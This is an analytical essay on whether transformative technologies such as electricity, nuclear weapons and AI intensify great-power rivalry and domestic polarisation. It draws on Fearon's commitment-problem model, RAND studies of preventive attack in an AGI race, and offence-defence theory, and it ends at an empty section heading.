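# Do transformative technologies intensify great-power rivalry and domestic polarisation? AI and the historical record

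## The claim, its three parts and the terms it uses

Steam power, electricity and the computer each changed how people made goods, fought wars and communicated. Economists have studied these technologies mainly as sources of growth, while political scientists, historians and policy analysts have asked whether they also set leading states against each other and divided citizens of the same country. The spread of artificial intelligence since 2022 has revived both questions. Some writers now argue that AI will push the United States and China into a contest resembling the Cold War and divide the societies that adopt it, and that the world will therefore lose part of the prosperity AI offers. Others reply that politics shapes technology more than technology shapes politics, or that most great inventions caused neither kind of conflict.

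### How proponents state the claim

Jeremy Shapiro, research director at the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, gives one of the fuller versions of the claim in *The Next Great Transformation* (2026), an essay for The Ideas Letter. Governments fear that losing an AI race would mean slower growth, military disadvantage and dependence on others, so they spend heavily on chips and data centres and tighten export controls. Shapiro thinks this race obscures a deeper danger. AI may eliminate or fragment jobs, make skills obsolete faster than institutions can adapt, and weaken the link between work, income and status. Societies that cannot absorb such changes, he writes, become "politically volatile, strategically erratic, and ultimately weaker competitors".

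Shapiro takes the reasoning from Karl Polanyi's book *The Great Transformation* (1944). Polanyi held that for most of history markets were "embedded" in social and political institutions. Attempts in the nineteenth century to free the market from those institutions, and to treat labour, land and money as ordinary commodities, caused severe dislocation, and people looked for protection from it. Polanyi called this pattern, in which markets expand and society pushes back, the "double movement". The pushback can be democratic or authoritarian. In the early 1930s German governments chose deflation and austerity to stay on the gold standard, the system that tied currencies to gold. This passed the Depression straight on to their citizens, many of whom then turned away from democracy. After 1945 Western governments built welfare states instead, and Shapiro credits these with much of the West's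 staying power in the Cold War.

The German example only partly fits the claim about technology, because the gold standard was a monetary rule and Polanyi's argument begins with markets. Shapiro himself adds the earlier step from new technology to market dislocation. He also lists globalisation and immigration among the causes of today's discontent, and says that AI intensifies a loosening of social ties that had already begun. He believes that welfare states can prevent the backlash, so he claims only that technology does the damage where governments fail to cushion its effects.

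Shapiro largely takes the rivalry between states as given. Christian Ruhl and Stephen Clare examine it in Founders Pledge's *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* (2024), which they wrote for philanthropic donors. In their account, states that compete over technology try to outdo each other militarily, grow deeply suspicious of what their rivals are planning and set up government agencies that work in secret. They investigate seven effects, which they group under a higher risk of war, a higher risk of accidents, and the spread of dangerous technology. Ruhl gave examples of accidents in *Christian Ruhl on Preventing World War III, US-China Hotlines*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast. They include Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test that contaminated the Marshall Islands in 1954 and gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness, and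 a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant. Ruhl and Clare say they are very uncertain how large the seven effects are and, for some, whether they raise or lower the danger. They also find that competition has historically sped up and even caused new technologies, which is partly the reverse of the claim.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe joins the foreign and domestic halves in *AI Governance* (2022), a chapter in an Oxford handbook. He asks readers to treat his argument as a set of hypotheses. A technology with very broad uses enlarges the economy by making existing processes cheaper and new ones possible. It also disrupts the old processes and the social and political relations that depend on them, so some groups and countries lose even while total wealth rises. Workers, firms and owners of assets who merely expect to lose may resist the technology, sometimes to the point of revolution,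 and states that foresee a change in their relative strength may turn aggressive. The winners could in principle compensate the losers and leave everyone better off, but the costs are hard to identify in advance and so hard to insure against.

Others put the case more starkly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that AI could "rupture the balance of power" and raise the odds of conflict between great powers. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, drew on history in an April 2026 column, arguing that the Industrial Revolution created extraordinary wealth, but extremism and two world wars followed before the victors built a stable international order.

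### Three propositions and a premise

These arguments combine three propositions that need separate tests:

1. A technology of this kind intensifies rivalry between great powers.
2. It intensifies political conflict within countries.
3. The resulting losses offset some or all of its economic gains.

Applying them to the present takes a further premise, that AI is a technology of the relevant kind.

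Rivalry abroad and conflict at home can occur separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The proposition about losses requires that technology intensify at least one of them, and testing it also requires comparing the resulting losses with the technology's gains. Suppose a technology adds 10 units to a country's annual output and the trade wars and strikes it causes take away 3. Conflict then offsets 30 per cent of the gain, but the country is still richer than before. The calculation excludes losses from any trade war that would have happened without the technology.

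Proponents also differ on what would be lost. For Shapiro the main loss is national strength, because a divided country competes badly however good its technology. Policy Center for the New South's *AI Exacerbates the Impacts of K-Shaped Developments in the World* (2026) connects AI to widening inequality, and inequality to both polarisation and geopolitical tension. The brief also argues that low wage growth could weaken consumer demand and slow the economy. That could happen without any political conflict, so it does not support a claim about the harm done by political conflict. The most extreme loss appears in Carvalho (2025), who explores a path on which human-level AI concentrates the economy, breaks democratic institutions and ends in a collapse of human productivity. He calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks a world of abundance and unprecedented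 freedom is also possible.

### General-purpose, transformative and dual-use

Much of the literature speaks of *general-purpose technologies*, a concept that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) give three criteria on which economists and economic historians largely agree. Such a technology must have great potential for continual improvement. It must be pervasive, with many sectors using it in many ways. It must also have strong complementarities, so its full benefits arrive only after changes in other technologies and, usually, in skills and organisation.

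Electricity meets all three. After the dynamo of 1866 and the transformer of 1886, engineers kept improving it for decades, and it spread through lighting, communications, transport and machinery. Factories gained most once new machine tools let each machine run on its own motor. Armed forces also used electricity, which made it *dual-use*, the term for anything with both civilian and military applications.

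Aircraft show that a dual-use technology need not be general-purpose. They carry both passengers and bombs, and designers have improved them continually, but Ding and Dafoe exclude them because aircraft propulsion has a limited range of applications. People speak of the computerisation of an army, but there is no similar word for aircraft engines. Dafoe's handbook chapter, which uses a looser definition, does list aviation as a general-purpose technology. The difference matters because anyone who tests the claim against history has to decide which cases to include.

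Nuclear weapons are a clearer case. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) calls them *transformative* because they permanently changed warfare and international relations, although neither the weapons nor nuclear power had the wide economic uses of electricity. The core of "transformative" in the paper is practically irreversible change, which no motivated group could undo even with the necessary knowledge and resources. Nuclear fission is dual-use, since it also runs power stations, but the bomb is only a weapon, so the nuclear arms race is evidence about transformative weapons. Anyone who reasons from the bomb to AI has to explain why a technology used mostly in offices would affect states in the same way.

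Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place the agricultural and industrial revolutions a level above any single invention. Kempe draws a comparison with an upheaval of that scale, in which machines, empires, mass politics and nationalism all changed together, so it is hard to say how much of what followed was due to the machines.

On the premise about AI, the evidence is fairly good. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, checked generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or computer code, against three very similar criteria:

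- **Adoption.** About 17 per cent of American firms used some form of AI in March 2026, according to a representative Census Bureau survey. The consultancy McKinsey reported 88 per cent in November 2025, from a sample with far more large corporations. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.
- **Further innovation.** Developers have built many products on top of the models, including agents that write and test software with little supervision.
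- **Improvement.** The cost of training a model of a given size halved roughly every eight months through 2024.

Baily and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI qualifies, and analysts at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reached much the same conclusion. Generative AI is widely used, though most workers still use it only in limited ways.

Proponents seldom address a tension in their argument. Shapiro writes that AI is "not just another general-purpose technology", and Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, suggests that it could become a "revolutionary" one, yet both draw lessons from earlier technologies. The more AI differs from steam and electricity, the less anyone can learn about it from their history, whether the lesson is alarming or reassuring.

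### Rivalry, arms race and war

Ruhl describes *great powers* as states with global interests. *Great-power rivalry* is a lasting relationship in which two of them treat each other as their main threat and compete over security, wealth and influence. One form of it was the space race, which the United States and the Soviet Union kept up for nearly two decades, as Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, recalls in *The Tech High Ground* (2026). An *arms race* is a narrower term for a rapid military build-up by two states, each reacting to the other, as when Britain and Germany built battleships before 1914. Ruhl notes that many scholars of international relations dislike the phrase "AI arms race" because they reserve "arms race" for weapons. *War* is organised fighting, such as the First World War.

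*Cold War-style competition* means a rivalry in which states build up arms, form blocs, distrust each other and try to deny each other technology without going to war. Such a rivalry can last for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and never fought each other directly. Evidence that a technology led to export controls therefore supports a claim about rivalry but not one about war. Rivalry can still do considerable harm in peacetime, as in 1954, when fallout from an American nuclear test sickened Marshall Islanders and Japanese fishermen.

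### Polarisation and unrest

*Affective polarisation* is dislike and distrust between supporters of opposing parties. An example is an American who would be unhappy if their daughter married someone from the other party, even if the two families agree about taxes. *Ideological polarisation* is distance between policy positions, such as the gap that has opened since the 1970s between the voting records of Democrats and Republicans in Congress. *Unrest* covers riots, violent strikes and sabotage. The Luddites, English textile workers who began smashing machinery in 1811, are the usual example.

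Most Luddites could not vote, and mass parties did not yet exist, so cases from that period are poor evidence on how party supporters feel about each other, though they can show whether machines caused unrest. Shapiro uses "backlash" for everything from electing a populist to supporting a fascist regime, so each of his examples must be matched to the kind of conflict it illustrates.

### What would count as evidence

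The order of events is not enough to show that a great invention contributed to a catastrophe decades later, because such pairs are easy to find. A researcher also needs some idea of what would have happened without the invention, which comparisons can help provide. Ding and Dafoe, studying how electricity affected the military balance, compared it with the submarine, which arrived in the same period and also disrupted warfare but was not general-purpose. Russia kept pace with Britain in submarines but fell behind in electrification. Differences between the two armed forces in general competence or culture cannot easily explain a gap that appears with only one of the technologies. Few arguments about technology and conflict include a comparison as careful as this.

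The choice of cases matters just as much. Kempe's column moves from the Industrial Revolution to the world wars and Hiroshima. A writer who began with a list of technologies, without knowing what followed each one, would also have to include those followed by little upheaval. Trajtenberg (2017), in *AI as the next GPT*, concludes from the wider record that "dismal prophecies" about great technological advances rarely come true, although he expects many occupations to vanish.

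Linking events to technologies by date can also mislead. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce a list of five technological transformations: 1770–1800, 1825–1850, 1860–1900, 1930–1950, and 1980 onwards. Together these cover about 160 of the 256 years from 1770 to 2026, so a war or revolution in a randomly chosen year is more likely than not to fall inside one. The First World War falls in a gap, and counts as a result of electricity and steel only if one allows for a delay. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, did find that steam and electricity had big effects on productivity only after a substantial lag. But if the delay can be any length, any technology can be blamed for any later war, so a fair test fixes the period in advance.

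Finally, the cause has to come before the effect. Dafoe told the 80,000 Hours podcast that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition forces states through it. If he is right, rivalry produced some of the technologies that appear to have caused it. The order of events matters for domestic polarisation too. By Shapiro's account, the move from factories to services had weakened unions and local economies well before AI arrived. Chatbots released in 2022 cannot have caused the populist movements that grew out of those losses in the 2010s.

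## Sudden shifts in power and the incentive to attack early

Technology might intensify great-power rivalry by changing which state is stronger. New machines and weapons rarely reach every country at once, and a state that expects a rival to pull ahead may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call the underlying difficulty a *commitment problem*: a rising state cannot make a binding promise not to exploit its future strength, so a declining one may not trust any deal it offers.

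### Why states fight when a deal would leave both better off

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that fight over territory or trade end up with less to divide. Some peaceful division should therefore leave both better off than fighting. James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why sensible leaders still fail to agree on one. Sometimes they misjudge each other, because each side has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength and resolve. Fearon also showed that war can break out between leaders who understand each other perfectly, if one of them will later have both the power and the incentive to break the bargain.

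Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced this argument to four premises:

1. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits that continues year after year, and nobody can hold them to an agreement about future years.
2. Either side can use force to lock in an expected share of everything still to come.
3. Using force destroys some of the benefits.
4. The balance of power changes over time.

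The rising state is still the weaker bargainer today, so it has to offer its rival enough to prevent an attack. It can hand over what is available now, but it cannot credibly promise to be generous later, when it will be strong enough to demand more. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

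In Fearon's argument, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it does not expect to be invaded. He gives the Gulf War of 1991 as an example. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil. In the usual account of the security dilemma, where steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions. States in Fearon's model have no such doubts.

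Powell thinks misjudgement alone is a poor explanation for some wars. British leaders made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s, when they were unsure how much he wanted. By 1939 they were much surer, and they went to war because they had concluded that no concession they could accept would satisfy him.

### A worked example

Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and both value next year's benefit at δ = 0.9 of this year's. Endless peace is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. War destroys a share d = 0.2 of this total, and the winner keeps the remaining 8. The declining state would win a war today with probability p = 0.6, but from next year only with probability p′ = 0.5. As in Fearon's model, the rising state sets the terms each year and offers its rival just enough to prevent an attack.

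The declining state can expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 from fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most the whole benefit this year, worth 1. A war next year would be worth 0.5 × 8 = 4 to it, so the rising state will offer peace terms worth only 4. Those terms are worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 today. Waiting therefore brings at most 1 + 3.6 = 4.6, which is less than 4.8, so the declining state attacks.

War leaves both states worse off. An equal split in every year would be worth 5 to each, while war gives the declining state 4.8 and the rising state 3.2. The rising state would be willing to promise the equal split, but both states can foresee that next year it could cut its rival's yearly share from 0.5 to 0.4. The rival would gain nothing by fighting over the cut, since war would then be worth no more to it than the smaller share.

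In general, the declining state attacks when

p − δp′ > (1 − δ)/(1 − d)

In the example the left side is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, so there is war.

If the same ten-point fall takes ten years, at one point a year, the left side in the first year is 0.6 − (0.9 × 0.59), or about 0.07, and it gets smaller every year after that. It never reaches 0.125, so the peace holds. To keep the peace in the first year, the rising state must leave its rival about 0.55 of the benefit, which is feasible. When the whole fall came at once, it would have had to hand over 1.2, more than the entire benefit of 1.

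The speed of a shift in power therefore matters more than its size. The rising state can concede only what exists this year, because nobody believes its promises about later years. If the shift is slow, it can spread its concessions over many years. Even a fall from 60 to 20 per cent would not cause war if it happened at one point a year, but a drop from 60 per cent of more than about seven points in a single year would.

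### Which assumptions carry the result

The example is close to the threshold, and modest changes to it restore the peace:

| Version of the example | p − δp′ | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall from 60% to 50% in one year | 0.15 | 0.125 | War |
| Same fall at one point a year | 0.07 or less | 0.125 | Peace |
| Sudden fall, but war destroys 40% | 0.15 | 0.167 | Peace |
| Sudden fall, but next year counts for only 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Peace |
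| Sudden fall, but the declining state sets the terms | 0.15 | 0.35 | Peace |
| Sudden fall, but war destroys 90% | 0.15 | 1.0 | Peace |

The declining state's incentive to attack depends heavily on who sets the terms of a settlement. In Fearon's model, the rising state sets them and keeps everything the two sides save by avoiding war. In Powell's version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps the savings, so it has much less to fear from waiting. It would attack only if it expected its chance of victory to fall from 60 to below about 28 per cent in a single year. Real negotiations presumably lie somewhere between the two, so the model is more useful for identifying what raises the danger than for predicting a particular war.

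The destructiveness of war has an even stronger effect. Once war destroys 90 per cent of the benefit, the threshold reaches 1, which the left side of the formula can never exceed. Even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would then not make an attack worthwhile.

The example also assumes that the winner of a war keeps everything permanently. If the loser could recover in five years, the winner would have suffered the losses of war and still face the same rival. The example further assumes that states cannot transfer power by agreement. Fearon points out that a rising state may benefit from giving up some of its new strength, since this can prevent an attack on it. European diplomats practised "compensation", under which a state that gained territory allowed others to make matching gains.

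Both models treat each state as a single decision-maker. When Powell relaxes that assumption, a ruling faction may choose war because victory would help it stay in office, even though peace would be better for the country as a whole.

If the model is right, technology is dangerous when it moves power between rivals quickly. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". Electricity, for example, took decades to spread through industry. But a new weapon or a railway line to a frontier can change a state's chances in war much sooner.

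### Germany, Britain and the early nuclear age

Germany in 1914 is the best-known case of a great power that feared a rival's growth. Russia was enlarging its army and using French loans to build railways that would bring troops to the German frontier faster. German planners expected Russia to complete much of this by about 1917. The shift they feared would therefore take about three years, and it depended partly on railways, a technology that was already decades old.

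Fearon argues that the model's logic applies to this case. German leaders ran a serious risk of a general war partly because Russian military power seemed to be growing dangerously. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or its ally Austria-Hungary, but it could have followed a bolder policy in the Balkans, which leaders in Berlin and Vienna feared would break up the multinational Austro-Hungarian Empire. Even if Russia had wished to promise restraint there, Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

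He does not conclude that this fear alone caused the war. At the start of the July crisis, German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which does not fit well with a plan to fight Russia before it grew stronger. They also misjudged their opponents. When Russia's foreign minister warned that his country would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, German leaders discounted the warning because they expected some bluster from Russia whatever it intended. Railways and rearmament contributed to the fear of decline that made Germany readier to gamble, but they do not explain the misjudgement that made the gamble look safer than it was.

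Fearon also quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. That would make the commitment problem very common. But a list of wars leaves out the power shifts that ended peacefully, including the largest of the period.

The American economy overtook Britain's in total output during the 1870s and went on growing faster. Although Britain had the world's strongest navy and a long land border with the United States in Canada, it never fought to stop the American rise and gave ground step by step. In 1896 it agreed to submit a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana to arbitration, as Washington had demanded. In 1901 it gave up its treaty right to an equal say over a canal across Central America, and in 1903 a tribunal on which a British judge held the deciding vote settled most of the Alaskan boundary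 in favour of the United States. This resembles the slow version of the worked example, in which the declining state accepts slightly worse terms each year because no single year's loss is worth a war.

The British case fits the model, but factors other than the slow pace of America's rise could have kept the peace. Canada was hard to defend, Germany, France and Russia were nearer and more threatening, and many in Britain saw the Americans as kin and valuable customers. A faster American rise might also have ended peacefully. The contrast with Germany does rule out the simpler view that a technologically dynamic newcomer must eventually fight the leading power.

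Nuclear weapons brought a much faster shift in power. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the cost of deterring it indefinitely. If that cost threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, he wrote, Americans would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment. Powell treats the letter as evidence of a related motive for attacking, which is to escape the endless expense of guarding against a rival. The prospect of losing its advantage led the American president to consider the idea, but the United States did not attack.

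### AI as a possible sudden shift

Writers who expect AI to cause a war are usually thinking of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed humans at a broad range of tasks, or a still more capable *superintelligence*. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence. If that state will soon be able to dictate terms to everyone else, other states have little reason to believe its promises to share the gains.

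The argument depends on what leaders believe. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists the premises behind a potential Chinese attack on American AI. The first is that China expects to be left almost completely powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. A government that expected AI to add only a few percentage points to its rival's growth rate would not have this reason to attack.

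The research organisation RAND has done much of the detailed work on this. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) built a framework of the variables that affect the risk and applied it to three scenarios. They judge the absolute probability of war to be low, and find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. Most popular accounts instead have a desperate laggard striking first. The formula above suggests one reason for the difference. Its left side can never exceed p, the attacker's present chance of winning, so a weak state has little reason to fight however grim its future looks. A state that already held AGI might have a high chance of winning now and much to lose when others caught up.

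In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the race would end in war only if AI gave leaders a motive to use force and they then decided that force was a good idea despite its risks. The motive could be strongest if leaders thought a rival was about to win the race and become far more powerful. Mueller lists four capabilities that AGI's advocates have said it could provide: offensive power against which other states cannot protect themselves, defences that make a country invulnerable even to a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools to manipulate an adversary's political system. He says that leaders' beliefs about the pace of progress matter more for deterrence than the true pace.

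Those beliefs could also discourage an attack. Chinese leaders might be content to let American firms reach AGI first, expecting to copy the results and use them more effectively. Bombing or sabotaging American laboratories would then destroy research that China hoped to obtain by espionage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a paper on the geopolitical risks of an AGI race, uncertainty could make the pressure to act early especially strong, but it could also deter leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing they cannot judge.

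Contributors to the same volume disagree about timing. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and assumed that armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Miles Brundage forecast that AI would be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. The shift in power would look more like the slow version of the worked example on Mueller's timetable. A third contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that a faster and more open race could be safer, because it would shorten the period in which states misread each other's progress. Fearon's model of decline implies that speed is dangerous, but this conflicts with Kreps's argument only if fast progress opens a gap between the rivals, since two states that advance quickly together do not change their relative strength.

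### Nuclear weapons and the value of an AI lead

Thirty years after his original article, Fearon plays down the danger in another chapter of the volume. He thinks AGI is unlikely to let any state conquer a nuclear-armed rival, because it would first have to enable either a strike that destroyed all the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

He thinks a successful disarming strike and an effective missile shield are both very unlikely. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. A missile shield would have similar problems, and a determined enemy could get round it by smuggling bombs into the country. No leader could have much confidence in a computer's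 estimate of success, however intelligent the computer was.

Economic size also matters less under these conditions. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even an AI-driven boom would therefore not let one nuclear power overrun another. In the terms of the worked example, nuclear weapons raise the cost of war towards the level at which no shift in power makes an attack worthwhile, and they limit how far a state's position can fall when its rival gets richer.

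An attacker would thus have to believe that AGI was about to end nuclear deterrence, and Fearon thinks that belief would be mistaken. Mueller and Brundage both object that leaders can act on mistaken beliefs, and Brundage warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it thought its deterrent was about to fail. Fearon partly agrees, saying that if AI made nuclear forces somewhat more vulnerable, states would build more weapons and change how they deploy them, which would be costly and could be dangerous in a crisis. He also admits that his argument would fail if AI could brainwash generals or heads of government.

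Fearon's earlier article suggests a further difficulty, because in it a declining state fights over the terms of a future peace, and those terms can worsen without any threat of invasion. A country far ahead in AI might dominate trade or finance and extract concessions much as an oil monopolist could. He answers that a nuclear state can resist coercion over its most important interests by threatening to escalate. The threat is not very believable for lesser interests, but those interests would not justify starting a war with a nuclear power either.

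Sabotage is harder to rule out. Besides missile strikes, Mueller's list of possible attacks includes hacking, killing researchers and damaging power supplies. Such methods may have few consequences for the attacker, especially if the victim cannot prove who was responsible, so the fear of nuclear war may not deter their use. A state that was losing might also accept retaliation in kind, since its rival would lose the stronger AI programme. But sabotage may only delay a rival, and it could escalate into the war that both sides wanted to avoid.

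### Proposals to reduce the incentive

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to maintain stability. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) explains that their scheme, "mutually assured AI malfunction", is modelled on nuclear deterrence. Any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. Critics doubt that threats of attack are a good basis for peace. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

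Game theory gives some reason to doubt that rivals will show restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the simplest version each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding "wonder weapons" or the option of a first strike makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns.

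Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, start from the belief they consider most dangerous, that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They advise the United States to prepare for that belief being either true or false, by making its AI industry resilient enough to withstand attack and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. In the model, this might help because resilience lowers a rival's chance of stopping American progress by force, while good countermeasures mean the United States would lose less if it came second and so would have less reason to strike first.

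Protection of this kind is expensive, and Mueller concedes that it could slow AI development. An attacker can target whichever part of an AI industry the defender has left exposed, whether laboratories, chip factories, power lines or staff. Hardening also takes time, which would give a rival considering sabotage a reason to act before the work was finished.

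## Whether technology that favours attack causes wars

A commitment problem arises when power shifts from one state to another. A new weapon might also lead to war between states whose relative strength stays the same, if it makes attacking easier than defending. Political scientists call this idea *offence–defence theory*, and many have used it to explain the First World War.

### The security dilemma

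In 1903 a British officer, W. G. Nicholson, wrote a memo about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built one, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted a good deal of money. Nicholson recommended building because the worst outcome was to be the only side without a railway, and he did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

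*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), quotes this memo. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states can seldom protect themselves without making others less safe. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary complained that it could only be meant for attack, since Britain's own navy could never bring British troops closer to Berlin. He overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that Britain could seize in any quarrel.

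Jervis argued that the severity of this dilemma depends heavily on the *offence–defence balance*, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. Suppose a state adds 100 units of force that it could use for an attack. If each side can restore its safety by adding half as much as the other just added, the rival adds 50, the first state adds 25, and the build-up dies out after the two have added about 133 and 67 units in total. If each reply has to be 20 per cent larger than the addition before it, the additions run 100, 120, 144 and so on without limit. The balance also matters in a crisis, because where striking first brings a large advantage, two governments that both want peace may each attack for fear that the other will.

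The danger of war also depends on whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, peaceful states recognise each other, an aggressor gives warning by what it buys, and treaties can ban offensive weapons. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they could not start a fight. Most weapons are harder to classify. An army that holds a line of forts can usually leave it to attack, and a peaceful state may want offensive forces to recover lost territory or help an ally.

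Jervis combined the two conditions into four cases:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | The most dangerous case. Peaceful states behave like aggressors, and crises easily turn into wars. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists but is mild, because each side gains more safety from its arms than the other loses. Most periods of history fit here. |
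| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | There is no dilemma, but aggression can succeed. States get some warning of it. An example would be two nuclear powers that rely on missile submarines which are easy to hunt down. | The safest case. Europe in the 1900s would have fitted here if its leaders had understood their own weapons. |

Jervis puts Europe before the First World War in opposite corners of the table, in the most dangerous case because of what leaders believed and in the safest because of what their weapons could do. The theory therefore has two versions, one about the real balance between attack and defence and one about leaders' beliefs about it, and evidence for one may count against the other.

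### The cult of the offensive

By 1914 fast-firing rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railways had given defenders a large advantage, as recent wars in America, South Africa and Manchuria had shown. Yet Stephen Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, found that generals, politicians and popular writers across Europe insisted that attackers had the advantage, and every European power adopted an offensive military doctrine between 1892 and 1913. The French general Ferdinand Foch tried to prove that better firearms help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and at ten shots a minute they fire 10,000 more. The sums are correct, but the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored that the defenders would be shooting from trenches at men crossing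 open ground.

Van Evera's later article, *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998), describes ten ways in which easy conquest, or a belief in it, makes war more likely. States grab territory because it is easy to take, or because their existing borders are hard to defend. They keep more secrets, bargain harder and take each other by surprise. They also gain more by moving first. Suppose a surprise attack turns a one-to-two disadvantage in numbers into a two-to-one advantage. This could decide the war if an attacker needs only one and a half times the defender's numbers to conquer a country, but would achieve little if it needs three times.

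Van Evera finds most of these dangers in the crisis of July 1914. Russia and France mobilised early to avoid being caught unprepared. Austria-Hungary and Germany tried to present the rest of Europe with a fait accompli, partly because they feared Russia's growing strength.

Jervis compares the armies with the navies. Admirals knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns protected a fleet in port, so each navy prepared to defend itself while the armies rushed to attack. The governments and the quarrel were the same for both, which makes it more likely that beliefs about attack caused the armies' haste. The comparison does not show that those beliefs caused the quarrel itself. The same powers had settled several earlier crises without war, which Jervis admits his theory cannot easily explain.

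### Van Evera's test on two centuries

The First World War is a poor test of the theory, because scholars largely built the theory to explain it. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, makes this objection. Van Evera's later article covers more ground. He rated eight periods of European history by how far military and diplomatic conditions favoured aggressors or defenders, and compared the ratings with the amount of war between great powers:

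| Period | Military conditions favoured | Military and diplomatic conditions together favoured | Leaders thought the two together favoured | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defenders | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1816–56 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1856–71 | Neither | Aggressors | Aggressors | Medium |
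| 1871–90 | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defenders | Defenders | Aggressors | High |
| 1919–45 | Aggressors | Aggressors | Aggressors | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defenders | Defenders | Defenders | Low |

War matches the column on beliefs more closely than the columns on real conditions, mainly because of 1890–1918. Geography also fits the theory that war is more likely when attack is easier. Prussia, and later Germany, had borders with few natural barriers and started more major wars than any other power. Britain and the United States were protected by water, and although they joined many European wars, they seldom helped to start one.

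The fit is less impressive than it looks because Van Evera estimated the ratings himself, knowing when the wars had happened. Much of the explanation also comes from diplomacy rather than weapons. Prussia could attack Denmark in 1864 and Austria in 1866 because Britain had withdrawn from continental affairs and Russia no longer cared to preserve the balance of power. Fearon argues that counting such behaviour as part of the offence–defence balance comes close to saying that war is less likely when states act to prevent it.

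### Railways, guns, tanks and nuclear weapons

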